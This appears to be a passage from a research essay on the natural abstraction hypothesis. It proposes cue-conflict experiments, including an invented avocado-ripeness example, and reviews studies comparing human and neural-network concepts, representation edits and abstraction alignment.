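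After the training, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases when the networks had to learn new categories from a single example each. Accuracy on photographs chosen to fool classifiers rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains suggest that human similarity structure reflects something about the world, since an arbitrary habit shouldn't help a network recognize birds or flowers. But people also defined most of the categories in these tests, so the structure may help partly because it fits the way people label things. A stronger test would use outcomes that don't depend on human labels, such as whether an object floats or breaks.

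### Which people?

All these comparisons assume there is a human answer to match. In the test with broadly different categories, the average participant agreed with the other participants' majority answer only 62% of the time. The trained networks therefore matched the majority better than a typical person did. A majority answer usefully summarizes a group, but it may not describe how any one member sees the pictures.

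Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures. A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considers such variation strong evidence against the hypothesis. People have nearly identical brains, the commenter argues, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions. AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another, so they should be even less likely to converge on the same concepts.

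Defenders reply that a culture's vocabulary reflects what its members have encountered, not what they can recognize. People who have never seen snow may have no word for it, but they would quickly treat it as a distinct kind of thing once they saw it. Some defenders also weaken the claim that every observer shares one set of abstractions. They suggest that the world might offer a limited set of options, from which each culture chooses according to its needs and tools. This version allows for differences between cultures, but it predicts much less about which concepts a given AI system will have.

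How much people vary depends on the concept. Lu and colleagues cite shape biases of about 88% for children aged four to six and 96% for adults. People differ far more in which cues they use to identify the actor in a sentence, with English speakers relying on word order and Italian speakers on verb agreement. An average over such different groups can be misleading. If one group gives a cue a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, a model with a weight of 0.5 matches the human average but resembles neither group.

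English and Italian speakers presumably share the concept of an actor even though they weight cues differently, so "the human abstraction" can't mean a particular set of weights. A model shares that abstraction if it picks out the same actors as English speakers in English and as Italian speakers in Italian, and if its weights shift between the languages as the speakers' weights do. A model that relied on English word order in both languages would match English speakers' weights but would not have the abstraction the two groups share.

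Some differences can't be reconciled like this. If two cultures agree on all the facts but still disagree about whether a deceived customer consented, they may have different concepts of consent. A model can't match both with a single concept, and a high score against one culture's answers would be evidence only that the model shares that culture's abstraction.

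## Designing a test of shared abstractions

Studies of cue conflict have mostly measured one or two things at a time, such as which cue determines the response or what a model's internal states contain. To find out whether a model and people share an abstraction, researchers need several of these measurements for the same concept. The procedure proposed below combines methods from separate experiments.

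1. Check that people and models recognize each cue when it appears alone.
2. Measure how reliable each cue is for each observer.
3. Present conflicts of several sizes under several neutral prompts.
4. Fit the cue weights, and test whether the observer weighs the cues or switches between them.
5. Compare the model with the spread among people, and with how consistently each person answers when tested again.
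6. Predict the answers to new conflicts.
7. Change the model's internal representation of a cue and see whether its answers change.

Suppose people and a vision-language model estimate how many days, from 0 to 10, an avocado has been ripening. They see a photograph of the skin, a written note about how the fruit feels, or both. The results in this example are invented.

### Fair conditions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) distinguishes what a system knows (competence) from what it does in a particular test (performance). For example, infants stare longer at an object that floats in midair than at one that rests on a surface, so they seem to know that unsupported objects fall. They drop their toys because they have poor motor control, not because they know nothing about gravity.

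Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, some networks confidently label patterns that look like noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People wouldn't give that answer unprompted, but when they had to choose from the network's labels, they agreed with it more often than chance. In the avocado test, people and the model should therefore see photographs at the same resolution and answer on the same scale. Hu and Frank, cited in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, found that extra task demands can hide what a model is able to do, so the response format should also be simple.

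*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows why the choice of stimuli matters. In an earlier study, researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognize the object. Shrinking the crop slightly more lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but computer vision programs' accuracy by only 14. The researchers concluded that the programs lacked features critical to human recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with crops chosen for a network and found that it also had a sharp drop, but for different crops than people did. Its probability of a correct answer fell by 99 percentage points.

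Even careful researchers can mistake a weak model's failure for a fundamental difference between humans and models. Firestone's example of a deep difference was judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine CNNs had performed at or near chance on this task after training, but they had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet, and it solved these problems with high accuracy.

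### From single cues to weights

The first step is to show the photographs and notes separately. If a model's estimates don't change with the fruit's age when it sees only photographs, it can't read that cue, and a low weight for the photograph would reveal little about its concept of ripeness. People need the same check. The note also shouldn't mention color, because neither cue should contain the other. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* shows conflict images with this fault, in which the textures contain shape information.

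The single-cue estimates also give each cue's reliability. The experimenter should use many different fruit of each age, because a model that always gives the same answer to the same photograph would otherwise appear perfectly reliable. Suppose the estimates have a standard deviation of 1 day from the note, 0.5 days from a clear photograph, 1 day from a slightly blurred one and 2 days from a heavily blurred one. The photograph's ideal weight is then 0.80 when clear, 0.50 when slightly blurred and 0.20 when heavily blurred. For simplicity, these figures apply to both people and the model, but in a real experiment each observer would need its own ideal weights.

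To create a conflict, the experimenter pairs a photograph typical of a fruit at 5.5 days with a note typical of one at 4.5 days. The ideal answer is 5.3 days with a clear photograph and 4.7 with a heavily blurred one. Other items use smaller conflicts and reverse their direction. The prompts ask for the fruit's age in different words without mentioning skin or feel. If the weights the model gives the photograph and the note vary a lot between these prompts, the model has no stable default to compare with people's.

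The spread of the answers then distinguishes weighting the cues from switching between them. With the clear photograph, the standard deviation would be 0.45 days for ideal weighting and 0.75 days for random switching with the same average.

### The range of human answers

Suppose that 40 people give the clear photograph an average weight of 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between people. Some of that spread is measurement error, which a second session can estimate. If the difference between a person's two weights has a standard deviation of 0.085, the error in one session is 0.085 / √2, or 0.06. The real spread among people is then

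√(0.10² − 0.06²) = 0.08

A model with a weight of 0.70 is one standard deviation from the human average, so it differs from the average person no more than many people do. A model with a weight of 0.35 is more than five standard deviations away.

The experimenter should also check whether people form distinct groups. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns, such as "penguin", among 100 people. Each participant assumed that others shared their meaning. If shoppers divide in a similar way over ripeness, a model might match one group closely and the others not at all.

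### Predicting new answers

A model can match people on every item in an experiment and still use a different method. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell whether a line made of several segments closed into a loop. It was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people. But when the lines changed from black to another color, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people scored 91% with white lines. The task also didn't require seeing the whole loop. A network limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels was right almost 90% of the time, apparently by detecting loose ends on short segments.

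The sixth step is therefore to predict answers to conflicts that were not used to fit the weights. Suppose the experimenter makes the note vaguer, and the standard deviation of note-only estimates rises from 1 day to 2. An observer who follows the ideal rule should then increase the weight of a slightly blurred photograph from 0.50 to 0.80. The experimenter can write down this prediction before running the test, then repeat the test with a new variety of avocado.

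Barua and colleagues compared their formula for predicting a model's preference between text and image with simpler and more complex versions. The formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in preferences when they fitted the weights of the two cues, and 48% to 72% when they fixed both weights at 1. Adding a term that let the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image made almost no difference, which supports treating the cues as independent evidence.

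The strength of each cue should come from the tested model's own answers, because access to the model's encoder is not enough to predict how strongly an image will affect them. Vankadaru and DuTell instead used CLIP, the image encoder that several of their models contain, to measure how well each picture supported an answer. On new images, this measure explained at most 7% of the differences in outcome, and for some models its predictions were worse than a constant guess.

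### Changing the representation

When a multiple-choice question contains a misleading cue, a model that doesn't choose the answer the cue suggests may have rejected the cue, missed it or made an unrelated mistake. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) points out that the answer alone can't distinguish these cases. Editing a model's internal states can show whether its representation of the cue affects its answer.

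In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. Closer objects usually appear lower in a photograph, so the researchers rendered scenes in which the closer object was higher. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for only 42.8% of these scenes, although a probe of its internal states identified the closer object in 99% of them.

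To test whether the model could use this information, Zou and Marttinen averaged its representation of each object, giving c_A and c_B, and calculated

z = v · (c_A − c_B)

where v is the direction in the model's internal states that best separates closer objects from farther ones. A positive z means that the model represents object A as closer. In that case, the edit moved A's representation along v and B's in the opposite direction, and for a negative z it did the reverse. The edit thus strengthened the model's own estimate and didn't supply the correct answer.

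Accuracy rose to 71.4%. Edits in random directions left it at 41.5%, and telling the model not to rely on position or size lowered it to 36%. In photographs where vertical position was misleading, the gain was smaller, from 75.0% to 80.6%. Gemma-4-12B became less accurate on photographs after the edit, so researchers can't always correct a model by editing a representation they can read.

The edit was also very large, about as long as the model's average internal representation of a piece of its input, so the result shows that depth information can determine the answer, but not how much it normally contributes. In the avocado test, the experimenter could avoid this problem by first finding the change to the representation of skin color that raises the model's photograph-only estimate by one day. If the model gives a clear photograph a weight of 0.8 when both cues are present, the same change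 should then raise its estimate by about 0.8 days.

An edit may fail because the experimenter found a poor direction. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to CLIP's representation of words reliably changed its behavior, but color was harder to manipulate because its representation was weaker and more entangled with other information.

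Researchers can also switch off a model's internal features. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one condition, doing so raised a model's error rate from 17.5% to 59.2% on words printed in a conflicting ink color, but had little effect when the word and color matched. The features were also active in many other contexts, and the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a color, so switching them off may have disrupted more than the model's handling of conflict.

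### Three possible results

The table shows three invented sets of weights for the photograph. The ideal weights are the same in each case.

| Result | Observer | Clear photograph | Slight blur | Heavy blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | Ideal observer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| All three agree | People | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| | Model | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| People and model agree, but not with the ideal | People | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
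| | Model | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| People and model differ | People | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| | Model | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

If people's weights, the model's weights and the ideal weights all agree, then people and the model both treat the photograph and the note as evidence about the same quantity and weight each by its reliability. This is the most favorable result for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the ideal weights depend on each observer's precision and not on human habits. It doesn't show why people and the model agree, since the model may have learned its method from people.

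If people and the model agree with each other but both rely on skin color more than the ideal estimate does, good estimation can't explain their shared error. The model may have read advice that dark avocados are ripe, or both may have learned from fruit whose color was a better guide. The ideal could also be wrong, for instance because errors in the two cues are correlated. This result is good evidence that the model judges ripeness in a human-like way, but weaker evidence that the world favors judging it that way.

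Suppose that, in this example, the model differs from people because it hardly changes the weight it gives each cue when the photograph is blurred. It may still have a concept of ripeness, because it can estimate a fruit's age from either cue. But it would disagree with people about fruit whose cues conflict, because it combines the cues differently.

Weights can also differ because precision differs. If the model's estimates from clear photographs had a standard deviation of 0.25 days, half that of people's estimates, its ideal weight would be 0.94 instead of 0.80.

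### Why natural latents don't determine cue weights

The main theoretical difficulty is that the definition of a natural latent depends on cues agreeing. In the exact version given by Wentworth and Lorell, a fruit whose color and feel disagree has probability zero, so the theory implies nothing about how to judge it.

The approximate version of the translation theorem allows cues to conflict but hardly constrains how observers classify those cases. Suppose Alice judges an avocado's ripeness by color and Bob judges it by feel. The two cues disagree for one avocado in 10,000, and both observers know this. Given Bob's answer, the remaining uncertainty about Alice's answer averages only about 0.0015 bits, so the theorem's guarantee holds almost perfectly even though they disagree about every avocado whose cues conflict.

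To predict cue weights, researchers also need a model of the errors. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains that weighted averaging is a special case that requires independent cues and Gaussian probabilities. A cue-conflict experiment therefore jointly tests whether observers estimate the same quantity and whether they make the same assumptions about errors.

Observers may differ only on the second claim. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that latents are particular to an environment, and that language models have mostly observed human-written text rather than the physical world. A model that learned about avocados from recipes could have the same concept of ripeness as a shopper but a different expectation of how often dark fruit is firm. To check this, an experimenter can tell both observers that storage has made skin color unreliable in this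 batch. If their weights then converge, the original difference probably came from their assumptions about errors. If the weights still differ, the observers may have different concepts or combination rules, or the model may have ignored the information.

Small conflicts make the experiment more relevant to ordinary judgments. With the clear photograph, an observer's two estimates of an ordinary avocado's ripeness would differ by more than a day about 37% of the time from error alone, so a one-day conflict is familiar, unlike a cat with elephant skin. But the noise that makes such conflicts common also makes ripeness a poorer natural latent, because neither cue alone determines it well. The concepts that best fit the theory therefore have cues that rarely conflict, which makes their cue weights the hardest to interpret.

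### Abstraction alignment

Another method examines which categories a model confuses, without using cue conflicts. In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024) start with a graph of human concepts that links specific categories to broader ones, such as "oak" to "tree". They assign the model's probability for each answer to the matching category, then add these up to get a probability for each broader category.

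The main measure, abstraction match, is how much of the model's uncertainty disappears at the broader level:

match = H(specific level) − H(broader level), where H = −Σ v log v

and v is the probability of each category at that level. Suppose a model gives "oak" 60%, "maple" 20% and "willow" 20%. Its uncertainty is 1.37 bits among the species but zero at the level of "tree", so the match is 1.37. If it divides its probability in the same way among an elephant, a mushroom and a bottle, which belong to three different broader categories, the match is zero.

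Boggust and colleagues applied the method to a small image classifier with 100 categories. Grouping babies, boys, girls, men and women under "people" removed 74% of the classifier's uncertainty about pictures of them. But most of its mistakes were between categories that belong to different broader groups. It was confident of a single category, or of a single broader group, in nearly half of its decisions but only 18% of its mistakes.

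Abstraction alignment can cover thousands of concepts without new human trials, while the seven-step procedure covers one concept at a time. However, abstraction alignment depends on a single graph that may not represent how any individual thinks. The graph here split vehicles into two groups arbitrarily, because every group had to contain five categories. The method also provides little information when a model is confidently correct, and it doesn't show which evidence caused a confusion. A model that confuses oaks with maples because of their outlines gets the same score as one that confuses them because of their bark.

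Experimenters could use the graph to find confusions worth testing in a conflict experiment. For example, the classifier divided its probability for one picture among "shark", "whale" and "dolphin". This is partly a mismatch with the graph, which groups sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, but Boggust and colleagues consider the confusion reasonable for a model that sees only small pictures. An experimenter could give a vision-language model a picture of a shark-like animal and a note saying that the animal breathes air and nurses its young, then measure how much each cue affects the answer.
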